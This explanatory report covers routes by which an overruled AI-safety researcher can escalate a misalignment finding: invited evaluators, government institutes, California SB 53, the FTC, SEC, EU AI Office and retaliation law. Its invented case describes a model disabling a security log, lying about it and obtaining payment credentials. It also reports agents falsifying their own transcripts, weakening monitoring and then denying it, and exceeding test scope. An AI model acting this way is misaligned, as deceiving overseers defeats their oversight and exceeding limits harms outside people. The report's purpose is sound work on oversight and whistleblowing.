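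Agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of those it checked. An investigator who uses logs to check a model's account, including in a review of the 12 runs, would therefore need to confirm that the model hadn't altered them.

METR had so much material to review that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. A review of 40 runs would largely avoid this problem because people could read the important parts themselves.

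METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that this concern influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. An evaluator that depends on invitations has to consider whether companies will invite it again, even when they aren't paying it.

The investigation did not bind OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed the company's own analysis, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

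### OpenAI's commitment to embed assessors

OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside safety auditors, but former employees have questioned whether it will follow through. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October letter from three dismissed members of the safety team, one of whom had been METR's technical contact. They urged the company to keep the commitment, and feared it might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to their communication with METR.

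How much the commitment helps an overruled researcher depends on its terms. If OpenAI lets staff speak to the auditors as freely as they would to colleagues, a researcher could bring them a rejected finding. If the auditors examine only questions that leadership has approved, as METR did in August, the people who rejected the finding could exclude it.

### Government institutes and state audits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how AI models behave. In 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the internet deliberately available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

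On 4 August, AISI published its own report on the model's behaviour, so the public learned of the problem without relying on the company's account. Anthropic's assessment of what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment followed on 23 October, alongside another independent report.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A researcher could write to either institute, but governments set them up to evaluate models, not to hear appeals from employees. Both have relied on developers' cooperation for access. An institute might be able to test a released model for similar behaviour, but would probably need the company's help to see the original 2,000 runs.

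Illinois's new law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first law to require such audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Annual audits are unlikely to work as an appeal. They follow their own timetable, so a researcher can't start one when leadership rejects a finding. The law resembles SB 53, which builds on companies' own safety frameworks, so auditors will probably concentrate on whether companies comply with those frameworks. If a company had committed in its framework to investigating signs of deception before release, an auditor might ask what happened to the report on the 12 runs. But the auditor could accept a record of leadership's review without deciding whether over-persistence was the right explanation.

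### Third Opinion

A researcher can get some outside advice without the company's permission. AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who want to ask about a concern without revealing confidential information. They can anonymously consult jointly selected independent experts over a secure platform.

The researcher would have to phrase the question carefully, because even the fact that an unreleased model lies about its logs may be confidential. They could ask about a public example instead, such as the OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then falsely denied it. They could also ask what evidence would distinguish deliberate deception from a badly written report, or how much weight to give a deception-linked feature that also responds to fiction.

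An expert could answer both questions, perhaps by suggesting a check of runs in which the feature was inactive, or by explaining that similar features often turn out to be poor evidence. Either answer could keep the researcher from escalating a weak case or help them write a stronger one.

But without the transcripts, the expert can't conclude that this particular model was deceptive, because they can't tell whether the researcher has described the runs fairly or left out an innocent explanation. Leadership could reasonably give a general opinion little weight, and citing it would also reveal that the researcher had consulted an outsider.

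### Who would have to agree in the invented case

Before an outsider could examine the 40 runs in which the feature was active, different people would have to agree:

| Route | Whose agreement the researcher needs | What the outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR, which must choose to spend time on the finding | Probably the runs themselves, through the team's access to internal tools |
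| External review under Anthropic's RSP | Anthropic's leadership, or the Trust if it requests a review | The Risk Report and answers to questions, but not necessarily the runs |
| An investigation like METR's at OpenAI | The company and the investigators, who negotiate the scope | The data the company supplies |
| A government testing institute | The institute, and the company if the institute needs its records | Probably the model, and the runs only if the company shares them |
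| An Illinois audit from 2028 | None to begin the audit, but the auditor must choose to pursue the finding | Records relevant to the audit |
| Third Opinion | An expert willing to answer | No confidential evidence |

Suppose the researcher works at Anthropic under the October 2026 arrangement, and leadership rejects the finding on 10 March. The researcher tells METR's team the next day. The researcher would be wise to ask the company in writing whether any of the material is off limits, since the company's encouragement to share information may not cover every restricted file.

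METR could read the 12 transcripts and check a random sample of 50 from the other 1,960 runs well before the planned release on 24 March. To find out why the model lied, METR might also need to repeat the tasks or suppress the feature, which could require help from Anthropic's staff.

If METR concluded that over-persistence didn't explain the false accounts, it could publish that view. Anthropic might require it to remove details of the model's architecture, but the number of false accounts doesn't obviously fall within the redaction categories the company has described. The chief executive and the RSO could still release the model on 24 March, but they would be going against the published advice of evaluators they had invited, and the board and the Trust would have an assessment that didn't come from management.

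At OpenAI, the researcher would probably need leadership to invite an investigator and include the 12 runs in the agreed questions. If the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about the runs, it might be able to insist on an outside review before approving the release.

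## Reporting to a government authority

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine its model, but government authorities can demand records that a company doesn't want to share, and some can seek fines or a court order. A researcher can contact these authorities without anyone's permission. However, most of them act on breaches of law, and few have staff who could investigate a misalignment finding, such as why a model gave 12 false accounts of disabling a log.

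### California's Attorney General

California's Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, is the main outside recipient of reports under SB 53. Covered employees, whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the office. Other employees can use the state's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. Either group can write to the office or call its whistleblower hotline, which serves workers in all industries.

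LawAI explains that the Attorney General refers hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, which reviews them and may investigate. If a company has broken SB 53, that authority is presumably the Attorney General, since nobody else can sue for the penalty. If a release is dangerous but lawful, no agency is clearly responsible for reviewing the report. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to people who use their internal channels, but it sets no deadline for the state to answer an employee.

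LawAI objects that SB 53 doesn't require the state to keep a report confidential or let the employee remain anonymous. California's hotline statute requires officials to protect the caller's identity during their initial review, but whether that protection continues afterward is uncertain. SB 53 adds some protection by exempting covered employees' reports from the public records law. Before the law passed, LawAI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), proposed a dedicated hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly so that companies could trust it with trade secrets, but California used its existing hotline.

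### Penalties and their limits

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Under the text in AGORA, large developers risk this penalty for breaking their own frameworks, making false statements, failing to report incidents, or failing to publish or send a required document.

The maximum penalty is small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, at less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue per violation. According to Forlini, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. Penalties for three would total at most $3 million, though the company's executives might worry more about a public finding that it had broken a safety law.

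SB 53 sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, even though covered employees can report such cases under SB 53. The Attorney General could believe a well-founded warning and still have no obvious way to act on it.

A lawsuit could still lead a court to review the technical question on its merits. To prove that a company should have reported an episode of deception, the Attorney General would have to prove that the episode met SB 53's definition. The company's experts would attribute the episode to over-persistence, and the state's experts would dispute that explanation. The court would have to decide between them, but the case would almost certainly end long after the release.

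### Why companies report incidents to a different office

Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. SB 53 gives no reason for sending employees' warnings elsewhere, but it is probably because the two duties come from different bodies of law. An incident may need an emergency response, while California's whistleblower rules are part of its labour code, which already had a hotline under the Attorney General.

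LawAI calls the separation "perhaps unusual", and it can mislead researchers about whether they are protected. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a portal where developers and members of the public, including researchers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents. But SB 53's protection for covered employees doesn't extend to warnings they send to OES. The general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law.

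A researcher's legal protection therefore depends partly on when they report. If they use the portal while the company still has time to file its own report, the company hasn't yet broken that rule, and the researcher's legal position is uncertain. Once the deadline has passed, the researcher could send almost the same report with much better protection. LawAI notes that the deadlines also give companies a reason to tell employees when they have filed a report, so that nobody mistakenly reports the company for failing to file.

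SB 53 requires a report made through the portal to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. OES must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. It has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. LawAI argues that OES and the Attorney General need access to specialist expertise to evaluate the reports.

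SB 53 lets the Attorney General and OES send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A researcher who wants OES to see a warning can therefore ask the Attorney General to forward it.

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the whistleblower provisions are inadequate as written, but that the state could make them work through how it interprets them. The gaps between the Attorney General's office and OES are a good place to start. The two offices could agree that the Attorney General will share technical reports with OES and that both will use the same panel of experts, which might not require new legislation.

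### What California did in 2026

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual summary of covered employees' reports, and OES must produce one of critical safety incident reports. Both summaries will contain only anonymous, aggregated information about reports the offices have reviewed. OES need not include reports from the public that it chose not to review.

California also appears not to have sought penalties under SB 53 itself in any public case. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the breach of Hugging Face and other incidents, he relied on older and broader laws. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

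This partly answers LawAI's objection from early in the year. The state still has to allege a legal violation, but nuisance law can apply to a dangerous activity that SB 53 doesn't specifically forbid. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks court orders as well as money, and those orders could change how OpenAI tests its models. However, the case followed an attack on another company. It would be much harder to call 12 false accounts a public nuisance when they had harmed nobody outside the developer.

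Bonta's investigation also showed how hard it can be for an authority to learn what happened inside a company. His office announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company allegedly acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this part of the case as an accusation of repeated obstruction, which the state has yet to prove.

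An employee can help most with this problem by telling investigators which files to request. Investigators who know that 12 particular transcripts exist, and which system records to compare them with, can ask for those files by name, and a blog post would not adequately answer that request. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI's incidents, or similar ones, to use its online reporting page.

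### "A federal authority"

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority", but doesn't define the term. LawAI thinks the term is broad but may not include members of Congress. It should cover agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It probably also covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could understand a misalignment finding better than most agencies but has no power to penalise a company.

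LawAI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. An agency can usually act on a misalignment finding only if the finding is also evidence of something the agency already regulates, such as misleading customers or investors.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency would investigate AI companies, one day after industry leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

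Each subpoena was about 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands and that it would send more to other organisations. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

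A researcher can send the FTC evidence without waiting for a subpoena. The most useful evidence would show a gap between what a company told its customers and what it knew. If the company in the invented case advertised that its agent "always gives an accurate record of its work", the 12 transcripts would contradict the advertisement. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so it could ask what testing supported the word "always". It wouldn't have to decide whether the model lied, because a false record misleads the customer either way.

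The FTC's power over unfair practices is wider, since it doesn't require a false claim. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. An agent that conceals what it has done to customers' systems might meet this test if the damage were serious. The invented case probably wouldn't, since the rate is only 0.6 per cent and there is no known damage.

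If the FTC wins or settles a case, it can impose conditions that last for years. Several of its privacy settlements have required companies to pay for independent assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order about AI safeguards would legally require a developer to give outside experts access, while METR and other invited evaluators have no such legal backing.

Politics might affect what the agency does with a report. Curi links the administration's focus on Anthropic to the company's warning in its prospectus that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. A researcher who wants a narrow answer about 12 runs can't stop an agency from using the evidence in a larger dispute with the company.

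### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC is the natural agency to report to when a company's safety claims mislead investors. Its anti-fraud rules apply to both private and public companies that sell shares, but a listed company makes many more formal statements that someone can check. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026.

Anyone can submit a tip to the SEC online, and a person with a lawyer can submit one anonymously and remain eligible for an award. If the SEC collects more than $1 million because of a whistleblower's original information, it pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken this rule.

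The information must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Twelve false accounts in 2,000 runs might not be material at a company with many products. They would matter more if the company had told investors that its main product was safe to work without supervision.

The law on statements of opinion is especially relevant to an overruled finding. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. A company that calls its model's risk low without having done any real testing might therefore be misleading investors. But the Court also said that a company's opinion that its conduct is lawful would not be misleading just because it left out one junior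 lawyer's doubts, when six senior colleagues had approved.

Leadership would compare the researcher to that junior lawyer. The researcher's best answer would be that nobody had checked the other 1,960 runs, so the disagreement was about missing work as well as interpretation. If the company told investors that it had thoroughly investigated every sign of deception, the unchecked runs would matter much more than one employee's dissent.

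### Congress

Congressional committees can demand documents, call executives to testify under oath, hear from experts and publish what they learn, but Congress can't fine a company or rule on a technical dispute. CyberScoop reports that organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on prompts to restrain them.

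A congressional committee can ask questions without first finding that anyone broke the law, so Congress is, at least in principle, a better fit than a regulator for an honest disagreement. In practice, the committee's staff would have to prioritise one model's false accounts over everything else on their list, and members may care more about a striking transcript than about how often the behaviour occurs.

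Protection is also less certain. If members of Congress are not a "federal authority", a covered employee who warns them about a lawful danger can't rely on SB 53. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which proposed to protect AI workers who report to Congress as well as to regulators. The bill covered a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That wording would suit an overruled researcher, whose complaint is that leadership received a warning and responded badly.

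In September 2026, Bonta and other members of a bipartisan group of 25 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a stronger system, in which government investigators would have a broad mandate and direct access to companies' records, and would publish their findings. These investigators could examine an incident without first negotiating the scope of the investigation with the company, which METR had to do at OpenAI.

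### New York and Illinois

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James encouraged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through her office's secure whistleblower portal (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). Workers can submit complaints anonymously (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

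New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly places duties on companies. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The Act has no separate whistleblower provisions, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. For an overruled researcher, that law is in some ways better than SB 53. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is not catastrophic, and the authorities it lists include members of Congress. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, which an overruled researcher has already done.

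Illinois's SB 315, which requires monthly updates on internal reports, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Employees who report to outside authorities can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which has covered dangers as well as legal violations since 2025.

The three states therefore differ most when a researcher thinks a release is dangerous but can't show that it is illegal:

| State | Who can report such a danger | How serious it must be |
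|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York | Current and former employees, and many individual contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |

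Researchers can't choose the law that protects them most, because employment law usually depends on where a person works, and most frontier research happens in California. A New York researcher who feared that an agent might disable a hospital's alarms and kill five patients could report that danger with protection, but a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence might first have to identify a rule that had been broken. Neither state's attorney general has a technical tribunal that could decide whether the agent was likely to do this.

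### The European Union's AI Office

The authority best equipped to examine a misalignment finding may be in Brussels. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, and it can use several powers in turn:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
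2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

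An evaluation of this kind could settle much of the hypothetical dispute, because experts with enough access could repeat the 12 tasks with the log removed and see whether the false accounts continued. The Commission can order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, without first establishing that the company broke the law.

The Act also makes it easier to turn a scientific disagreement into a legal one. SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, whereas the AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A researcher could argue that leadership breached this duty by approving the release without checking the other 1,960 runs. The argument might well fail, because the law gives developers considerable discretion over how they assess risk, and 12 false accounts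 may not amount to a systemic risk. But the Office would have to consider whether the assessment was adequate, as well as whether the right people had signed it.

In November 2025, the AI Office launched an online tool for people with a professional connection to a developer to report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, attach files and remain anonymous. The Office can ask further questions and send progress updates through an encrypted inbox. The Office decides what to investigate, so a researcher can't force it to evaluate a model. Its powers apply most clearly to models already on the EU market, so it may be less able to act before a release.

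### Who the EU's whistleblower rules protect

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into national law, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach, though a reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough. Breaches include conduct that technically follows a rule but defeats its purpose. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office are protected on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

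The Directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months and at most six. They can publish without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company. An ordinary disagreement about over-persistence would not immediately meet any of these conditions.

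A researcher in Paris or Dublin can use these protections, but one in San Francisco probably can't. Anyone can send a report through the AI Office's tool, but the Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, and a Californian employer would argue that those laws don't govern its contracts with local staff. The AI Office isn't a "federal authority" under SB 53, and it is doubtful whether California's general law covers reports to a foreign agency. So although the AI Office has the best technical powers of any authority, it may be the riskiest for most American researchers to contact directly.

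A researcher in California could instead ask the state's Attorney General to alert the AI Office. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the bodies the state can send reports to, so the evidence itself may not reach the AI Office. If the company has a safety team in an EU country, a colleague there with first-hand knowledge of the finding could report it separately, with stronger protection.

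### Sending trade secrets

Evidence of misalignment almost always contains confidential information. For example, transcripts may reveal how an unreleased model reasons, and evidence that one of a model's internal features is linked to deception may come from unpublished research. Confidentiality alone doesn't prevent a researcher from reporting, but it affects what they should send and to whom.

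The codified text in Counsel Stack forbids frontier developers from enforcing contracts or policies that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. This should defeat most arguments based on a non-disclosure agreement. The company could still sue over trade secrets, however, because that claim doesn't require a contract.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret lawsuits if they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity is useful to a researcher who believes the company missed a reporting deadline. It is less useful to a researcher who reports a lawful danger, even though SB 53 protects the same report from retaliation. The Act also doesn't mention foreign officials. The EU's Whistleblower Directive separately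 allows whistleblowers to disclose trade secrets, but only if they meet its other conditions.

The immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, so a researcher can show a lawyer the evidence before deciding whether the facts suggest a violation. This is worth doing even when time is short. The lawyer can also contact the authority without naming the researcher and ask how it wants to receive sensitive files.

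A report should contain little beyond what an official needs to understand and check the allegation. In the invented case, it should include the relevant parts of the 12 transcripts, the matching system records and a description of how the researcher selected the runs. It should leave out the model's weights, its source code and the full set of 2,000 runs. The researcher can describe the feature as a pattern of activity that earlier experiments linked to deception, without explaining how to find it inside the network. Customers' personal data and emails with the company's lawyers should stay out unless the researcher's own lawyer advises otherwise.

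Leaving files out doesn't have to weaken the report. If the report identifies them precisely, the authority can demand them from the company, which then has to produce the originals or explain why it won't. This also counters the obvious defence that the researcher chose only the most alarming excerpts.

### What the researcher would send to California

As it stands, the researcher in the invented case has little to report to the Attorney General, because the case does not clearly fit any of SB 53's categories. The researcher could still send a tip, but might not have protection from retaliation or immunity for disclosing the trade secrets in it.

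Suppose two more facts come to light. Security staff used the disabled log to watch the agent, and in one of the 12 runs the agent used the gap to obtain working credentials for a large payment network. The company learned all this from the researcher's report on 1 March, rejected the report on 10 March and still plans to release the model on 24 March. By the end of 16 March, the researcher has found no sign that it told the state. On 17 March, the researcher could send the Attorney General a report of about two pages:

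1. "I look for deception in this company's AI models, and my job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents." This explains why the researcher is a covered employee. Someone who wants to remain anonymous should check how many colleagues fit the description.
2. "I have reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report a critical safety incident by 16 March. I also believe that its planned release on 24 March poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety."
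3. "In 12 of 2,000 runs, the model disabled a security log and gave staff a false account of it. In one run, it then obtained credentials that could have let it disrupt a payment network." The dates and run numbers follow.
4. "These runs happened during ordinary work, not in a test designed to produce deception." The researcher then takes the other parts of SB 53's definition in order and gives the evidence for each, including an estimate of the damage that one attack on the network could cause.
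5. "The company believes that the model was over-persistent and reported its work badly. I disagree because over-persistence does not explain the false accounts well. I have not checked the 1,960 runs in which the deception-linked feature was inactive, and I do not know whether the company has filed a report that I cannot see."
6. "Please ask the company for the complete records of these 12 runs, its written reasons for rejecting my report and a random sample of 50 of the unchecked runs. An independent expert should repeat the 12 tasks."
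7. "The attached excerpts contain trade secrets. I am disclosing them in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law." The researcher also asks the office to consult them before sending the excerpts to anyone else.

The fifth item may be the hardest to write because it gives the company its best arguments. But the company will make those arguments anyway, and an official who hears them first from the researcher has more reason to trust the rest of the report. Including this item also keeps the researcher from claiming to know what the model intended, which the transcripts alone can't establish.

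The researcher could also file the incident with OES, using the same dates and a shorter description. Because the report now alleges a missed deadline, California's general whistleblower law should cover it. The Attorney General could find out from OES within a day whether the company had filed anything, without knowing any machine learning.

The technical work would take longer, because the Attorney General would probably need to hire an expert to establish whether the model deceived the company to avoid monitoring. Seven days is very little time to find that expert, serve a subpoena and obtain the records, and SB 53 doesn't make the company wait. The quickest useful result might be a letter asking the company whether it had considered its duty to report. Its lawyers would then have to read the 12 transcripts before 24 March, and they might be less willing than the executives to sign off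 on over-persistence.

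## Retaliation claims and public disclosure

Suppose the company learns on 19 March that the researcher has written to the Attorney General, and dismisses the researcher the next day for mishandling confidential information. If the researcher sues, a court will have to decide why the company dismissed them, but not why the model gave false accounts of disabling a log.

The court may still hear evidence about the model, because SB 53 protects a covered employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. The company can argue that no sensible researcher would have seen a catastrophic risk in 12 runs, and experts for both sides might testify about over-persistence. But the researcher's belief only has to be reasonable, so they could win even if later experiments showed the model to be harmless. They could also lose if the court found their belief unreasonable, even if the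 model were badly misaligned.

### How a claim under SB 53 works

Under the statute's text in Counsel Stack, a claim has three steps:

1. **A protected report.** The employee gave information to a recipient the law lists, with reasonable cause to believe that it showed a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.
2. **A contributing factor.** The employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
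3. **The company's defence.** The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

California's standard jury instructions describe clear and convincing evidence as proof that something is highly probable. If jurors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway, the company should lose, because that is more likely than not but not highly probable.

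The same two burdens apply under California's general whistleblower law. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that law doesn't have to prove the employer's stated reason was false. Courts will probably read SB 53 the same way. The researcher could then admit to breaking a rule on confidential files and still win, if the report also contributed to the dismissal and the company can't prove its defence.

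In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the same court also held that the general law protects an employee who reports a violation to someone who already knows about it. If courts apply this to SB 53, a second warning to the executive who rejected the first could count as a protected report.

The first step is still the hardest for most overruled researchers. California courts distinguish reports of lawbreaking from debatable disagreements about policy, as an appeal court did in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012). SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if those dangers are catastrophic. In the original version of the invented case, nothing connects the 12 runs to a catastrophic risk, so the SB 53 claim would probably fail even if the company admitted that it dismissed the researcher for complaining about them.

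### When the company blames mishandled information

The researcher has a much better claim in the later version of the case, where the agent disabled a security log and obtained credentials for a payment network. The report to the Attorney General, with its excerpts from the 12 transcripts, would probably be protected. But suppose the researcher had also copied all 2,000 runs to a personal laptop on 16 March, against company policy, fearing that someone would delete them.

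The dismissal came one day after the company learned of the report, which is good evidence that the report contributed to it. An executive's message complaining about the report would be better evidence. The company might answer that its security team discovered the copying on 18 March, before anyone knew about the report. If records confirm that date and show that managers had already begun arranging the dismissal, the researcher could fail at the second step.

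Otherwise, the case would probably turn on how the company has treated others who broke the same rule. Suppose it caught eight employees copying restricted files to personal devices over the previous two years. If it dismissed one and warned seven, it would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed this researcher anyway. If it dismissed seven, it would have a strong defence, though the researcher's lawyer would ask why it hadn't dismissed the eighth.

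The company might describe both sending the excerpts to the Attorney General and copying the full set of runs as "mishandling", but the court would also have to consider them separately. Sending the excerpts is the protected report itself, so it can't also be an independent reason for dismissal, and SB 53 forbids the company to enforce a policy that prevents such reports. The report didn't require copying the full set of runs, so the company could cite that as an independent reason. If the researcher had also shown the transcripts to a friend at a university, the company would have a further reason that SB 53 doesn't exclude.

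If the company finds the copied files only after dismissing the researcher, it can't claim that they were the reason for the dismissal. California courts may still reduce what an employee recovers when the employer later discovers misconduct that would have justified dismissal.

### Injunctions, legal fees and damages

Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask for a court order before the case is decided, for example to get their job back temporarily. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it can't stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. In the invented case, the company would argue that the copying was unrelated.

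Even if a judge acted quickly and returned the researcher to work on 23 March, the retaliation claim would give the judge no power to delay the model's release on 24 March.

SB 53 lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins, which makes it easier to find a lawyer willing to take the case. The statute doesn't set an amount for damages. It provides that its remedies add to those under other state laws, and much of the money would come from those laws:

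- The general whistleblower law allows an employee to recover lost pay and other losses.
- The same law imposes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which goes to the employee. SB 53 has no such penalty for retaliation.
- An employee can also sue for a dismissal that violates public policy. This can bring damages for emotional distress and, if the employer behaved especially badly, punitive damages.

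The general law covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. A researcher who alleged a missed reporting deadline could seek the $10,000 penalty, but one who warned only of a lawful danger probably could not. The penalty is also small compared with the shares a researcher at a frontier company might lose. The Attorney General's penalties of up to $1 million cover breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, not retaliation.

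If the researcher's employment contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator may hear the claim instead of a court. The arbitrator should apply the same three steps, but the public might never learn the outcome.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The best-known recent dispute of this kind has not produced a ruling. In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Forlini reports that OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

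Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the company's head of safety called him to a meeting and said they no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three added that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

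**Balesni** had also worked on the investigation, but the letter defends his effort to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. The three wrote that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

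Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

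All three denied being the source for a September article in The Information about a new, less monitorable model design. They pointed out that the article had harmed their efforts to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

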